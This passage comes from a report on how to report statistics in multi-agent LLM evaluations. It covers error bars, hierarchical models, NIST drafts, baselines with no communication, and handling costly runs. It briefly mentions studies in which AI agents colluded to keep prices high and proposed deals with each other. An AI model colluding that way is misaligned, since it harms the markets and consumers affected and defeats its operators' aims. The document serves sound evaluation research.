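> Prices stayed high in 21 of the 50 runs with the profit prompt and private messages. This excerpt shows 6 of the 200 messages from run 31, which we drew at random from those 21.

Researchers who would rather show the clearest example can label it "the most explicit of the 21". Either choice is fine if the report tells readers which one was made. Emergence AI didn't say how it chose its "representative" runs. It also helps to print a randomly chosen run in which the event didn't occur, because agents in those runs may propose the same deals and then undercut each other.

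### What existing guidance covers

Much current practice comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score. If the questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, researchers should also report the number of groups and adjust the standard error. On one reading test, this adjustment tripled the standard error. Miller also recommends sampling several answers per question, comparing models question by question, and calculating in advance whether a test is large enough to detect the expected difference.

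Multi-agent studies can treat a run like a passage and report, for example, "200 agents in 10 runs". But Miller's standard errors rely on the normal approximation, which fails with only five or ten runs. The recommendations also do not cover event rules, crashed runs or discarded pilots.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents software for hierarchical Bayesian models that can handle evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Its example groups repeated answers by question and questions by subject area. A researcher could instead group agents by run and runs by condition, but would have to set up that structure, because the example has no level for agents that influence one another. The institute also published a statistical framework for assessing language-model judges in July 2025 and work on analysing agents' transcripts that October.

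NIST's own statistical guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), uses statistical models that separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report* explains that evaluators should state whether a score describes only the questions in the test or all similar questions. Researchers who test markets face the same choice between describing those markets and generalising to others. But the guidance demonstrates its methods on 22 LLMs that answered three sets of questions without interacting with each other.

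NIST's more practical guide, AI 800-2, was still a draft when the international network cited it in July 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March. According to the Princeton comment, the draft covers quantifying uncertainty, publishing results for individual test items, releasing transcripts and qualifying claims. The comment recommends adding a warning against treating a single run as proof of reliable performance. NIST has since drafted a broader testing framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which includes agentic systems and was open for comment until 6 October.

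The network's guide has good advice on record-keeping, but it excludes evaluations of agents, evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. A study of how often agents collude involves all three, though the guide notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

Two papers offer reporting guidance written for agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes reporting repeated trials, the severity of failures and how often people had to intervene, and archiving the agents' actions. For multi-agent systems, it also proposes a comparison with a strong single agent that has the same total budget for computing and tools. *PACE* (2026) recommends stating how the resources of the multi-agent system and the single agent compare, and publishing the outcome for each test item.

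Zheng and colleagues found that copies of a model changed their answers a lot just by writing to themselves, so an equal budget is a useful control for collective risks. But it does not isolate the effect of communication, which requires a comparison group whose members cannot communicate. Neither standard specifies such a group.

The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) require researchers to describe each agent's role, whether the system has one agent or several, and how agents interact with tools and users. They also cover records of each session. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a preregistered study that follows the guidelines, includes a raw transcript of every agent session. The guidelines are for software research in general, so a study of collusion would also need a rule for what counts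 as collusion and a baseline in which agents don't interact.

*ODD+LLM* comes closest to a checklist for groups of agents. It extends a standard format for describing simulations and covers who can see whose messages, the order in which agents act, how the software handles unusable replies, and the number of runs. It also has an item for controls without social interaction, but none for when the researchers chose their outcome measure, which conditions they dropped, or how often a judge was wrong. A researcher could describe the set-up with it, follow the network's advice on discarded settings, and add the event rule, the judge's error rates and the counts for each condition.

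### When repetition costs too much

A simulation as long as Emergence AI's may be too expensive to repeat 50 times. Luettgau and colleagues point out that a single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. The international network says it is an open question whether running versions of an evaluation that use less compute counts as good practice.

A team that can complete only three full runs can still publish useful results if it labels the study exploratory. It can then report that the behaviour can occur, or that it occurred in two of three runs, and leave claims about frequency to a larger study. It can also run a scaled-down version many times, with fewer agents, fewer rounds or a smaller model.

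The smaller version may give the wrong answer, however. Before running their full simulations, Downes and colleagues gave individual agents invented memories and recorded which letter they chose. With the observer wording, agents with empty memories chose M 68% of the time, and those with mixed memories also leaned towards M. With the player wording, agents with empty memories chose M 59% of the time, and those with mixed memories leaned away from it. These tests suggested that M would do better with the observer wording, but in the full simulations M won 7 of 20 runs with that wording and all 20 with the player wording.

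A few full runs can expose a large error of this kind. If the event occurs in 90% of runs of the simplified version, and the full version has the same rate, the chance of seeing five full runs without the event is 1 in 100,000. At a rate of 10%, that chance is 59%, so five such runs would be weak evidence of an error. The researcher should therefore use the full runs on conditions where the event is very common in the simplified version, and choose those conditions before seeing any full results.

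The best way to save money also depends on the behaviour, since short runs and small groups can each hide some kinds of failure.

Publishing every run lets several teams split the work of testing a condition. Three clean runs exclude only rates above 63%, but if ten teams each publish three clean runs of the same condition, the limit falls to about 10%. For this to work, the teams have to describe their set-ups in enough detail to show that the conditions match, and publish their runs whether or not anything interesting happened.
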